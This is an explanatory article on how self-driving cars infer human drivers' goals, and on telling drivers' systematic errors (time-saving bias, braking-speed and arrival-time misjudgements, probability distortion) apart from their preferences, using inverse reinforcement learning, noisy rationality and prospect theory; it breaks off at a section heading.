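# Telling a driver's errors from a driver's preferences

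## How a self-driving car predicts a driver from assumed goals

A self-driving car turning left without a green arrow has to predict what oncoming drivers will do. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) describes a hard case in which one car is approaching and its light has turned yellow. The self-driving car can complete its turn if the driver brakes, but turning will cause a collision if the driver accelerates to get through the light. To predict what the driver will do, engineers often assume that drivers want certain things, such as saving time and avoiding a crash, and act more or less sensibly to get them. The car then computes what a person with those goals would do.

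Drivers often don't take the action that the car calculates is best for their assumed goals. A driver who stops where the calculation favoured going may have slipped, may have misjudged the distance, may habitually overestimate the danger, or may care about something the engineers left out, such as a child asleep in the back seat. These explanations lead to different predictions about what the driver will do at the next intersection. Telling them apart matters even more if the car is meant to drive for this person.

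### Goals, actions and what connects them

A reward function formally represents a person's goals or preferences by scoring states and actions according to how much the person wants them. In driving research it is often a weighted sum. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, the roboticist Sadigh writes it as R = w · φ, where φ is a list of measurable features (distance to the lane boundary, distance to other cars, their speed and direction) and w lists a weight for each. Most people would call a driver aggressive if their weights favour progress over clearance.

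A policy is a rule that determines which action a person takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. For example, part of a driver's policy might be "brake for a yellow light if the stop line is more than forty metres away, otherwise continue." An observer can see the actions a policy produces, but not the reward function behind it.

The driver's decision procedure, including its biases and shortcuts, turns the reward function into the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this procedure a "planner" in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The term can be confused with the motion planner, the part of the self-driving car that chooses the car's own movements.

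Under the standard definitions in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025), the value of a policy is the total reward someone can expect from following it, with later rewards discounted, and an optimal policy has the highest value from every starting state. Both definitions depend on a reward function, so driving can only be optimal for a particular reward function. Braking at the yellow light can be optimal for a driver who dreads a fine and suboptimal for one on the way to a hospital, and we cannot call either driver mistaken without first specifying what they wanted.

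### Working backwards from driving to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumed decision procedure. It starts from recorded trajectories, which are sequences of driving situations and the actions the driver took in them. The engineer then assumes a decision procedure, the simplest being that the driver acts optimally. The algorithm proposes a set of weights for the reward function, computes how someone with those weights and that decision procedure would drive, compares the result with the recording, adjusts the weights and tries again. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most current methods as loops of this kind. Each round requires solving a planning problem again, which takes a lot of computation when there are many possible situations.

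Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a version of the method in 2004 that recovered different driving styles in a highway simulation, according to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025). The main alternative is imitation learning, which fits a policy directly to the data without inferring goals. Banerjee and colleagues consider imitation effective when data are plentiful and new situations resemble the old ones. When the situations differ, the car can still use an inferred goal to predict what a person with that goal would do, even at an intersection where nobody has recorded any driving.

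Even under ideal conditions, a driver's behavior doesn't determine a unique reward function. Doubling every weight or adding a constant to every score leaves the optimal policy unchanged. These ambiguities are harmless because they don't change the ranking of actions. A more serious ambiguity arises when the driver's decision procedure is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the observed policy is then compatible with any reward function.

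### Noisy rationality

An observer who assumes perfectly optimal drivers runs into trouble at the first slip. The assumption gives that action a probability of zero, so every reward function under which it was a slip drops out of consideration, including the true one. Most researchers therefore assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

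P(a) ∝ exp(β R(a))

Here R(a) is the reward the driver can expect from action a, and β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the driver picks the better action. Dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions gives the probabilities. Suppose that stopping at the yellow light is worth 1 unit more to the driver than going. The driver then stops 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and 95% at β = 3. These probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference in reward, so a value of β can't be interpreted without a fixed scale for the rewards.

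The car can use the same formula to infer a driver's goals from the driver's actions. Suppose a cautious driver gains 1 unit more from stopping than from going, a hurried driver gains 1 unit more from going, and the car starts by treating the two types as equally likely. At β = 1, a cautious driver stops 73% of the time and a hurried one 27%, so a single stop moves the odds to 2.7 to 1 in favour of "cautious", and three stops at three similar lights move them to 20 to 1. The car infers more from each action when it assumes the driver is more reliable, so at β = 3 one stop is enough to reach 20 to 1.

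Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by two economists, point out that econometric models of choice arrive at the noisy-rationality formula from a different premise. In those models, people always take the best action, but they respond to things that the observer cannot see. For example, a driver may brake for a cyclist whom the self-driving car's sensors have missed. If such unseen influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the choice probabilities have exactly the form above. A good fit to the noisy-rationality model therefore doesn't prove that drivers make errors.

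### The 50% limit

With two options, noisy rationality has a ceiling. Let Δ be the amount by which the reward of the better option exceeds that of the worse one. The probability of the worse option is then

P(worse) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

Because β is never negative and Δ is positive, the exponential is at least 1, and the probability of taking the worse option is at most one half. It reaches one half only at β = 0, when the driver is in effect tossing a coin. Kwon and colleagues say more generally that the closest the model can get to a suboptimal person is to make all actions equally likely. Pooling many drivers does not raise this limit, because if each driver takes the worse option at most half the time, the group does too, whatever the mix of coefficients.

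A majority choosing the worse option is therefore evidence against the model as specified, and the same percentage is stronger evidence in a larger sample. If every driver tossed a coin, seven or more out of ten would take the worse option about 17% of the time, but seventy or more out of a hundred would do so less than once in ten thousand trials. In a survey experiment by Kwon and colleagues, most participants chose to stop at the yellow light even when the stakes made stopping the worse choice.

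The words "as specified" cover the reward function, the beliefs ascribed to the driver, the formula and the list of options. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) trace the formula to a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce devised for choices among distinct alternatives, which movements through space are not. They showed people a grid with one path to the left of an obstacle and one equally good path to the right, and 47.5% chose the left. When they added two more paths on the right, nearly the same as the first, the standard formula predicted that the share for the left would fall to 23%, but 41% of participants still went left. A careless list of options can also push the prediction for the worse choice above the 50% ceiling. If stopping is worse than going by 1 unit, but the model contains three slightly different ways of stopping, then at β = 1 it predicts some sort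 of stop 52% of the time, so the test works only with two properly described options.

With that proviso, the ceiling gives a working distinction between noise and systematic bias. With noise alone, the driver still chooses the better option more often than the worse one, and the errors average out over many observations. A systematic bias is a departure from the optimum that recurs in the same direction in similar situations, so more data of the same kind will not average it out. If the bias is strong enough, the driver chooses the worse option more often. The test can miss a weaker bias, since one that lowers the better option's share of choices from 95% to 60% looks just like noise with a low β. It can also raise a false alarm, because a reward function that omits one of the driver's goals will make sensible choices look like a bias.

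Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show that noisy rationality can mispredict a person who behaves consistently. A commuter can walk to work by any of three routes and takes route A four days running, although route B is the shortest. The model still predicts route B for the fifth day because, with a fixed reward function, it treats each day's choice as independent of the last. Even if it gave route A a 27% chance each morning, the chance of four in a row would be only about 1 in 190. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential formula to whole policies, so that a person who has taken route A four times probably has a policy of taking it. This corrects the forecast but doesn't explain why the commuter favours A.

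If the reward function can be revised, the standard model can also account for those four days by raising the reward of route A. The commuter then appears to like the longer walk. Armstrong and Mindermann warn about this problem when they say that repeated suboptimal actions distort an inference that assumes noisy rationality. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, but a repeated mistake is inferred to be part of the person's goals.

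### From prediction to the car's own plan

The simplest way to use a prediction is to forecast where the other car will go and stay out of its way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) objected in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that this approach leads to defensive driving that other people find hard to read, and that it ignores how the other driver will react. Their motion planner solves one optimisation inside another. For each manoeuvre the car could make, it computes the response that would score highest on the driver's inferred reward function. It then selects the manoeuvre that scores highest on the car's own reward function, given that response.

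On a poster about their work, Sadigh and colleagues compare two self-driving cars changing lanes. One treats the human driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind, while the other merges ahead because it expects the driver to brake. Their planner also produced behaviour that nobody had programmed as a signal, such as backing up slightly at an intersection so that the human would go first.

This approach depends heavily on the driver model. Sadigh and colleagues learned the driver's weights from simulator data with a method that assumes noisy rationality, but their 2016 planner was built around the driver's single best response. A driver who is looking at a phone will not brake as the merge requires. Later work relaxed this assumption. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car probes the driver, for example by inching forward at an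 intersection, to learn about driving style or attention from the reaction. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018), the planner accounts for how car and driver influence each other, and the driver's response can be probabilistic.

An example with invented numbers shows how directly the driver model affects the car's decision to turn left. Suppose a completed turn is worth 1 to the car, waiting 0, and a collision −100. Turning is then better than waiting only if the chance that the driver runs the light is below 1 in 101. If stopping is worth 1 unit more to the driver than running the light, the formula gives a chance of 27% for β = 1 and 5% for β = 3, so the car waits in both cases. It turns only if β exceeds about 4.6. A car that is right about the driver's goals can therefore still make a dangerous turn if it sets β too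 high and so overestimates the driver's reliability.

### Predicting a driver, serving a driver, learning to drive

The left turn requires only prediction. *SocialTraj* (2025), for example, is a forecasting system that infers a single number for each nearby vehicle, roughly how much weight its driver gives to other people's interests, and uses it to predict the vehicle's path. Mistaking an error for a preference may do no harm here. A car that wrongly assumes the commuter likes route A will still correctly predict route A. The mistake matters when circumstances change. If roadworks close route A for a week, a commuter who had never discovered route B may keep using it after route A reopens, while one who enjoys route A will go back.

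This mistake matters more in a system that serves the driver, because the system acts on the goals it infers. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences that a team fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. If travellers take a slow road out of habit, a recommender that treats the habit as a preference will keep recommending that road.

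Even when people drive without error, their driving can be a poor guide to how they want to be driven. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator and later ride through some of the same tasks in four styles, one of which was a disguised replay of their own driving. The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own and to believe that the style they preferred was theirs. The sample was small and the driving was simulated, but the result undercuts the assumption that a car serves its owner by copying how the owner drives.

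The remaining use is to learn how to drive from human drivers. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a motion planner built for this purpose at the self-driving company Motional. DriveIRL generates about 50 to 150 candidate trajectories, discards those that fail a safety check, and scores the rest with a neural network trained on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. The training used the exponential formula, with the learned score in place of βR. DriveIRL inferred the goals of the expert who had driven Motional's own vehicle. For other cars, it used a simple car-following rule that involves no inferred goals.

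DriveIRL drove in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip, but the safety driver had to take over several times, according to *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes its successor at Motional. The successor searches for better candidate trajectories and learned to score them from 1,360 hours of driving. Training in both systems treats the candidate closest to what the expert did as correct, excluding candidates that would end in a collision. A habit that the experts share, such as leaving more room than they need or less than they should, therefore affects the score in the same way as their skill.

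## Driving judgements with a known right answer

To tell whether most driving is mistaken, an engineer needs to know the driver's reward function, which is what the car is trying to infer. Some judgements can be checked without it because physics determines the right answer. The time saved by driving faster and the moment an approaching truck arrives don't depend on what anybody wants. If people who are trying to answer correctly consistently err in the same direction, their preferences can't explain the error.

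### The minutes that a higher speed saves

The time saved by raising speed from V₁ to V₂ over a distance D is

time saved = D (1/V₁ − 1/V₂)

Raising speed from 30 to 40 km/h cuts a 10 km trip from 20 minutes to 15. Going from 110 to 130 km/h is twice the increase but saves only about 50 seconds. People tend to underestimate the time saved by speeding up from a low speed and overestimate it from a high one. Ola Svenson, a psychologist at Stockholm University, described this pattern in 1970 and later named it the time-saving bias.

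Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2018), in *Different heuristics and same bias*, gave four such problems to 123 Americans recruited online. In one, road improvements raise the average speed on road A from 20 to 25 mph. Road B is equally long and has an average speed of 35 mph, and participants had to say what higher speed would save as much time there. The right answer is 54 mph, about four standard deviations above the average answer of 41.5 mph (SD 3.1). In another problem, the speed on road A rises from 35 to 70 mph and road B starts at 20 mph. The right answer is 28 mph, but the average answer was 48 mph. Only 3% of all answers to the four problems were correct.

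Most of the wrong answers came from two simple rules. Almost half of all answers fitted a difference rule, which adds the same 5 mph and gives 40 mph for the first problem. Another 30% fitted a ratio rule, which applies the same 25% increase and gives 44 mph. Both rules lead to the same bias.

Peer and Gamliel (2013), in *Pace yourself*, consider a rule for directly estimating the minutes saved by speeding up from V₁ to V₂. The rule takes the saving to be proportional to (V₂ − V₁)/V₁. As they coded it, with speeds in miles per hour, it multiplies this fraction by one minute for each mile of the trip. The estimate divided by the true saving is then V₂/60, so the rule's estimate is too low when the final speed is under 60 mph and too high when it is over 60 mph. The same mistaken formula therefore produces both the underestimates and the overestimates that make up the bias. For an increase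 from 20 to 40 mph over 20 miles, it gives 20 minutes instead of 30. The rule only partly fits people's actual answers. Among participants with an ordinary speedometer in the first of three online studies, about 30% of answers about speeding up from 20 mph matched the rule, but fewer than 5% of those about speeding up from 50 mph did.

People make the same error when a liking for fast roads can't be the cause. Peer and Gamliel also describe an experiment by Svenson on factory output, in which people wrongly thought that raising production from 50 to 120 units an hour would save more time than raising it from 30 to 60.

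The bias also appears when people drive instead of calculating. In *The time-saving bias*, Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013) had 12 people drive 8.5 km in a simulator at 30 km/h, then repeat the trip fast enough to save exactly three minutes. The drivers could see their speed but not the time or distance. They needed to average 36 km/h, but they averaged 46 and saved 6.1 minutes. When they did the same over 28.3 km, with the first trip at 100 km/h, they needed to average 121 km/h, but they averaged 114 and saved only 2.2 minutes. These errors were about 1.7 and 0.9 standard deviations, respectively.

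A mistaken belief explains the two misses better than a preference does. A taste for speed would make people overshoot each time, so it can't produce both. A taste for moderate speeds could, if 36 km/h felt tedious on a quiet rural road and 121 km/h felt uncomfortable. But the drivers thought they had roughly hit the three-minute target, and their estimates of the time gained averaged 3.6 and 3.3 minutes. However, people who have been told to gain three minutes may also be inclined to report three.

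### Chosen speeds and the pace display

For a self-driving car, the error matters only if it changes what drivers do. In *Speeding and the time-saving bias*, Eyal Peer gave drivers a hypothetical trip on which they had to speed up from a low speed to arrive on time. Drivers with a larger bias gave higher estimates of the speed they needed, chose higher speeds, and went over the limit more often. This fits the arithmetic, because someone who underestimates the time saved by driving at 50 km/h may conclude that they need to drive at 60. These drivers underestimated the time saved, which doesn't fit the suspicion that people who like speeding convince themselves it saves a lot of time.

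Peer (2011), in *The time-saving bias, speed choices and driving behavior*, compared the time-saving bias with many other predictors, including age, driving experience, attitudes to speeding and past crashes. The bias was the best predictor of the speed that drivers thought they needed. It was the second-best predictor of the speed they would personally choose, after how often they committed ordinary traffic violations, which reflects a general willingness to break the rules.

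A related error affects the choice of route. When a trip has a fast stretch and a slow one, people judging its mean speed give too much weight to the distance covered at each speed and too little to the time spent at it. In a 2011 paper on mean speed and route choice, Svenson, Eriksson and colleagues asked people to pick the route with the higher mean speed. The participants' biased estimates predicted their choices significantly better than the true mean speeds did. A recommender that assumed correct arithmetic would have to wrongly attribute those choices to some other feature of the route.

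If drivers misjudge because of how a speedometer presents speed, a different display should help. Peer and Gamliel tested one that also shows the minutes needed to travel a fixed distance, such as 10 km, so that the driver only has to subtract. Among 112 students in Israel, it raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 43% for increases from 40 km/h, and from 54% to 74% for increases from 100 km/h. Many answers were still wrong, though only exact answers, allowing for rounding, counted as correct. Peer and Gamliel had also excluded between 13% and 28% of participants in each study because their answers contradicted the basic fact that going faster takes less time, so those who remained were probably better at the task than drivers in general.

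Herberz, Kacperski and Kutzner (2019), in *Reducing the time loss bias*, tested the same idea with videos of highway driving. They studied the reverse judgement, in which drivers overestimate the time they lose by slowing down. Showing the pace in minutes per kilometre helped only briefly, while a pop-up message giving the actual time loss in that situation removed the bias. Both studies improved people's estimates, but a further experiment on the road is needed to find out whether drivers with better estimates also choose different speeds.

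### The speed left after braking

Svenson and his colleagues also asked their 123 participants to imagine a driver who passes a school at 15 mph, brakes as hard as possible when a child runs out, and stops just in time. The participants estimated how fast the car would hit the child if it had been doing 25 mph. Their average answer was 14 mph. With a reaction time of one second, the right answer is 25 mph, because the car would reach the child before the brakes began to act.

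Participants may have imagined a faster reaction, since the question described an alert driver. But the average answer would still be wrong, because even a driver who reacted instantly would hit the child at 20 mph (the square root of 25² − 15²). Svenson, Eriksson and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of main actor, outcome and affect on biased braking speed judgments*, had earlier found the same overconfidence in braking among Americans as among Europeans. A driver who makes this error will think a little speeding past a school is much safer than it is, and an observer unaware of the error may think the driver doesn't care.

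### When an approaching vehicle will arrive

Before turning across traffic, a driver has to judge how long an oncoming car will take to arrive, which is called its time to collision. *The role of arousal in the estimation of time‐to‐collision of threatening stimuli* describes the usual laboratory task. An object grows on a screen as if it were approaching and disappears after about a second, and the participant presses a key when they think it would have hit. People usually press too early. A driver who made this mistake on the road would err on the side of caution, turning down some gaps that were long enough.

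Ignoring another vehicle's acceleration can become dangerous when it is speeding up, for example to get through a yellow light. A car 40 metres away at 10 m/s seems to be 4 seconds off, but if it accelerates at 2 m/s² it arrives after about 3.1 seconds. According to *Camera–Monitor Systems as An Opportunity to Compensate for Perceptual Errors*, errors about accelerating objects typically grow with the actual time to collision.

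The size of an approaching vehicle shouldn't affect a driver's judgement of when it will arrive. A vehicle of width W at distance d covers an angle of about W/d in the driver's view, and if it approaches at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of Wv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives the time to collision, d/v, which doesn't depend on the width. For a truck 2.5 metres wide and a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide, both 50 metres away and approaching at 15 m/s, the time to collision is 3.3 seconds. But the truck's image is about three times as large and grows about three times as fast, so a driver who relies on either cue alone will expect the truck to arrive first.

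People do tend to make this mistake, which the psychologist Patricia DeLucia described as the size-arrival effect. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* lists later experiments by Petzoldt, Beggiato and others in which people again judged that larger vehicles would arrive earlier. A driver with this bias would leave more room in front of a truck than in front of a motorcycle travelling at the same speed.

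*Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* contrasts the size-arrival effect with an opposite error, the size-speed illusion, in which large objects such as trains and aircraft seem to move more slowly than small ones. One proposed reason is the line of sight, because in studies of the size-arrival effect the object usually comes straight at the observer. Where people look may also matter. In one experiment, the illusion disappeared when small dots on the front of the objects drew participants' eyes to the same place. A driver model with a single correction for vehicle size could therefore get the direction of the error wrong at a crossing where vehicles approach from the side.

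### Drivers' ratings of their own skill

Self-ratings have a right answer in a weaker sense, since no more than half of all drivers can be better than the median driver. Svenson (1981), in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, asked 161 people in Sweden and the United States to rank either their safety or their skill as drivers within their own group. Among the Americans, 88% put themselves in the upper half for safety and 93% for skill. The Swedish figures were 77% and 69%.

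Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study with 1,203 American drivers after preregistering their plan. On a close copy of the original scale, 93% rated themselves safer than the median driver in their state and 91% more skilled. On a second scale, which let people choose exactly 50%, the figure for skill was 78%. On a third, seven-point scale, the average rating was above the midpoint by 1.4 standard deviations for safety and 1.2 for skill, which are very large effects. Ratings varied mostly within the upper half. On the first scale, 18% placed themselves among the safest tenth of drivers and fewer than 1% in the bottom 30%.

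If these people were typical of drivers in their states, at least 43% of them must have been wrong about their safety. We can't tell which ones, because nobody measured how they drove. Some may even have been right by their own standards, since a driver who values smoothness and one who values quick reactions can each be above the median by their own definition of skill. Preferences can therefore influence this rating in a way that they can't influence an estimate of minutes.

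Self-rated skill is also a poor predictor of a driver's other errors. In the 2018 survey by Svenson and his colleagues, its correlations with the five errors they measured all lay between −0.06 and 0.08. Knowing that its owner feels like an expert would barely help a car predict whether the owner misjudges braking.

### Choices that have no right answer

Physics alone can't determine the right speed, following distance or gap to accept. At 100 km/h, a driver 28 metres behind the next car is one second behind it. We can calculate what will happen if the car in front brakes hard, but someone still has to decide how much a small chance of a crash matters compared with saving a few seconds or having a more relaxed drive.

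Such a choice can hide a mistaken judgement. Suppose a driver believes that going from 110 to 130 km/h over 10 km saves two minutes, and values each minute at 1 unit. The driver will then accept up to 2 units of extra fuel, strain and danger. Someone who knows that the true saving is 50 seconds will accept that much only if a minute is worth at least 2.4 units to them. Both people drive at 130. A car that assumes both calculated the saving correctly will greatly overestimate how much of a hurry the first driver is in.

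People can also misjudge the danger side of the trade-off. Svenson and his colleagues told participants that a road where people drive at 30 mph has 100 deaths a year, and asked how many there would be at 40 mph. The average answer was 127. Accident statistics suggest that deaths rise with roughly the fourth power of speed, which gives 316. This benchmark is less firm than the others because the exponent varies between types of road. Other researchers represent misjudged danger with cumulative prospect theory, a general model of how people distort probabilities and outcomes.

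When people cross a road, the size of an approaching car can be both a source of error and a reasonable concern. In the pedestrian experiment in *Putting Up a Big Front*, people reached the far side of the lane slightly sooner in front of large cars than in front of small ones, after 6.47 seconds instead of 6.58. The difference was statistically reliable (a partial eta squared of 0.16) but small compared with the standard deviation between people, which was about 0.8 seconds. The pedestrians may have mistakenly thought that the large car would arrive sooner. They may also have found it more threatening, and extra caution in front of a heavier vehicle is hard to call a mistake.

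Economists can separate drivers' errors from their preferences if they are willing to assume what drivers want. In *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior*, Tscharaktschiew (2016) treats speeding caused by overestimated time savings as a welfare cost that drivers unknowingly impose on themselves. The physical part of such a calculation is secure, but the rest depends on the value the economist assigns to the driver's time and safety, and the driver might disagree with it.

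### One driver or the average driver

Traffic engineers can often work with averages. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, observe that the rule-based driver models in common simulators capture important aggregate patterns but reproduce the variation between individuals poorly. A self-driving car waiting to turn left faces one driver, so it matters whether an error holds for that driver or only for the group on average.

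The simulator study by Eriksson and colleagues had only 12 drivers, so their results can be checked individually. Starting from 30 km/h, all 12 gained more than the three minutes they aimed for, with gains from 3.6 to 10.2 minutes. One could have safely predicted the direction of each driver's error, but not its size. Starting from 100 km/h, nine fell short and three overshot. Peer and Gamliel found an even weaker tendency at high speeds. Among their American participants with an ordinary speedometer, 87% of wrong answers about speeding up from 20 mph were too low, but only 57% of wrong answers about speeding up from 50 mph were too high. A car could reasonably predict that a given driver will underestimate the time saved by speeding up from a low speed, but at highway speed, predicting the direction of the error is close to guessing.

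The car could predict one driver's error only if that error also stayed the same from one occasion to the next. The best evidence for this in the simulator study is a questionnaire in which the same drivers estimated the speeds they would need. Those who named higher speeds on paper also tended to drive faster in the simulator, with correlations of 0.74 for the low starting speed and 0.61 for the high one. But with only 11 and 12 people, the true correlations could be anywhere from weak to very strong. All the answers also came from a single session, so they can't show whether someone would make the same error a month later.

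Svenson and his colleagues also measured consistency within a session using Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the people who make larger errors on one problem also make larger errors on similar ones. It was 0.92 for braking but only 0.53 for time saved. People were more consistent in how they reasoned, with about 60% using the same rule on at least three of the four time-saving problems. The difference rule was more common than the ratio rule. Svenson (2021) again found, in *Biased judgments of the effects of speed change on travel time*, that people used different rules that lead to the same bias. A car could therefore predict a driver's estimate more closely from the driver's rule than from the average error alone.

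That knowledge wouldn't carry over to other judgements. Of the five errors in the 2018 study, only those about fatal accidents and stopping distance were significantly correlated (r = 0.54). Someone who badly misjudges time saved may be good at judging braking. The rationality coefficient β often serves as a single measure of how error-prone a driver is, but one number can't represent these differences, so a car would have to learn each error separately.

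All of these figures come from questionnaires, screens and simulators, and real driving differs in ways that could shrink the errors or make them irrelevant. A driver with a navigation app can see the arrival time change and doesn't need to calculate it. A driver can also keep watching an oncoming truck until the gap is clear, as evidence-accumulation models describe, instead of judging from a one-second view. A commuter who has driven at the same speed for years may not be estimating anything. Participants in an online survey also have less reason to think hard than drivers whose safety depends on the answer.

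Eriksson and colleagues report that Peer and Solomon (2012) questioned taxi drivers and other motorists during journeys through slow city traffic. Both groups misjudged the time they could save, but the taxi drivers overestimated it by less. The time-saving bias therefore also appears on real trips, at least in what drivers say. A car that corrected a taxi driver for the average motorist's error would overcorrect.

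## Distorted risk and unmodelled goals as rival explanations

A driver approaching a yellow light often can't know whether it will turn red before they get through. Going on will probably save time, but it may lead to a ticket or a collision. If most drivers stop when the car calculates that going on is better, engineers can change the driver model in two ways. They can keep the reward function and assume that drivers distort the risk, or they can keep assuming that drivers choose sensibly and add a missing goal to the reward function. Both changes can fit the same recorded stops, but stopping is a mistake only under the first.

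### Cumulative prospect theory as a driver model

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory in 1992 to describe how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people distort both the outcomes and their probabilities. A value function describes what happens to the outcomes:

v(R) = R^α for gains (R ≥ 0)

v(R) = −λ(−R)^η for losses (R < 0)

When α and η are below 1, each extra dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. When λ is above 1, people are loss-averse, meaning that a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. A weighting function describes what happens to the probabilities:

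w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With typical values of γ, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. The formula for losses is the same, with δ in place of γ. If an action has several possible gains, the theory applies w to the probability of doing at least as well as each one, which is why it is called cumulative. The weight of each gain is the difference between its value of w and that of the next better gain.

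Kwon and colleagues multiply each distorted outcome by its weight and add the results to get a distorted value for each action. They then use this value in place of the expected reward in the noisy-rationality formula.

They illustrate the bias with a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters as α = η = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69, and *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses these values for some of its simulated people. With these values, the 80% chance counts as 61%, and the distorted value of the gamble is 44, compared with 57.5 for the certain $100. The model therefore predicts that most people will take the $100 at any β above zero. Noisy rationality can't predict that majority if the reward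 is simply the number of dollars.

For a driver, the distortion of rare losses matters most. With the same parameters, a loss with a 5% chance of happening counts as if the chance were 11%, and one with a 95% chance as if it were 85%.

### The yellow-light experiment

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 Americans on a crowdsourcing site to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would get them a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late, for which they would also be fined. The light had either a 5% or a 95% chance of turning red. Some questions stated the chance as a number, others described the experience of earlier drivers (the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars), and others gave no figure. Participants answered first with an eight-second limit and then without one.

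Most participants chose to stop under every condition. Kwon and colleagues classify stopping as the better choice when the light has a 95% chance of turning red and the worse choice when it has a 5% chance.

They then fitted both models to the percentages of participants who stopped. They scored each model by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between predicted and actual percentages, so lower scores are better. The prospect-theory model averaged −5.7 and noisy rationality −3.3. If these are natural logarithms, the typical mismatch was about eleven times smaller with prospect theory. The whole advantage came from the 5% case, as the two models did about equally well in the 95% case.

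The fitted prospect-theory model implies that participants in the 5% case overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. The percentages can't establish how much of each distortion was present, because deterrence depends roughly on the perceived chance multiplied by the perceived cost, so doubling either has the same effect. A driver who seems to overestimate the cost of a ticket may also just mind getting one more than the experimenters assumed.

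### Whether stopping was a mistake

Nobody in the experiment lost any money, and the experimenters decided what the outcomes were worth. A $500 ticket costs $25 on average if the light turns red 5% of the time, and $475 if it turns red 95% of the time. Stopping is worse in the first case and better in the second only if the fine for lateness is between those two amounts and drivers care about nothing else. But real drivers also worry about hitting someone, and many dislike breaking the law. If the fine for lateness is $50, stopping at a 5% risk is sensible for anyone who would rather lose $1,000 than run a red light. When the question gave no probability, participants had to guess how likely the light was to turn red, and a high guess would also have made stopping sensible.

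To check whether participants were trying to choose well, Kwon and colleagues included questions on which one option was much better than the other. Participants chose the better option on 93% of these questions, so it's unlikely that they answered carelessly or followed a rigid rule such as "always stop". This doesn't rule out a modest extra concern, which would change their choice only when the two options had similar expected rewards. Kwon and colleagues conclude that whether people choose suboptimally depends most on how close the expected rewards are.

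The options in their cup-stacking study were even closer in average value. A person and a robot arm built a tower together, and the person could aim for a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 points that collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21 points. In an online survey of 50 people, a large majority chose the stable tower. The prospect-theory model scored −8.7, against −1.3 for noisy rationality.

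Choosing the stable tower, the supposed mistake, loses one point on average. The unstable tower stands one time in five, and its 105 points are only 5.25 times the stable tower's 20. The stable tower is therefore the right choice for anyone to whom 105 points are worth less than five times as much as 20 points. It is also the right choice for anyone who thinks the unstable tower will stand 19% of the time instead of 20%. The survey participants had to judge this chance from five videos, one of which showed the unstable tower standing.

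With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, cumulative prospect theory predicts that people will choose the unstable tower. It weights the 20% chance as 26%, which gives the unstable tower a distorted value of 15.7, against 14.0 for the stable one. The model fitted the survey only because its parameters could differ from these standard values. Overweighting a small chance of success makes the unstable tower more attractive, so it can't explain why the majority chose the stable one. Mild risk aversion can explain that choice without any distortion of probability.

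Economists usually count mild risk aversion as a preference. Expected-utility theory, their standard account of rational choice under risk, lets people value outcomes as they like, provided they weight them by the true probabilities. But when the stakes are small sums of money, there is a good argument for calling risk aversion a bias. Someone with $50,000 who thinks about their total wealth should barely notice the difference between gaining $20 and gaining $105. Even if they value wealth by its square root, which is a substantial degree of risk aversion, they should take the gamble. Someone who prefers the certain $20 seems to be considering the gamble in isolation from everything else they own. Points in a game aren't money, though, and it is hard to say what 105 of them are worth to a participant.

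The field's vocabulary reflects the ambiguity between error and preference. *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026) has "biases" in its title but describes the parameters of prospect theory as reflecting "risk attitudes and value preferences". It may help to consider the parameters separately. A 5% chance has a correct weight, so someone who knows the chance and still acts as if it were 11% can fairly be called mistaken. There is no correct value for λ, which sets how much worse a loss is than an equal gain. A driver model can include both probability weighting and λ, and calling the combination a bias assumes without argument that λ reflects an error.

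### Scoring a model on the answers it was fitted to

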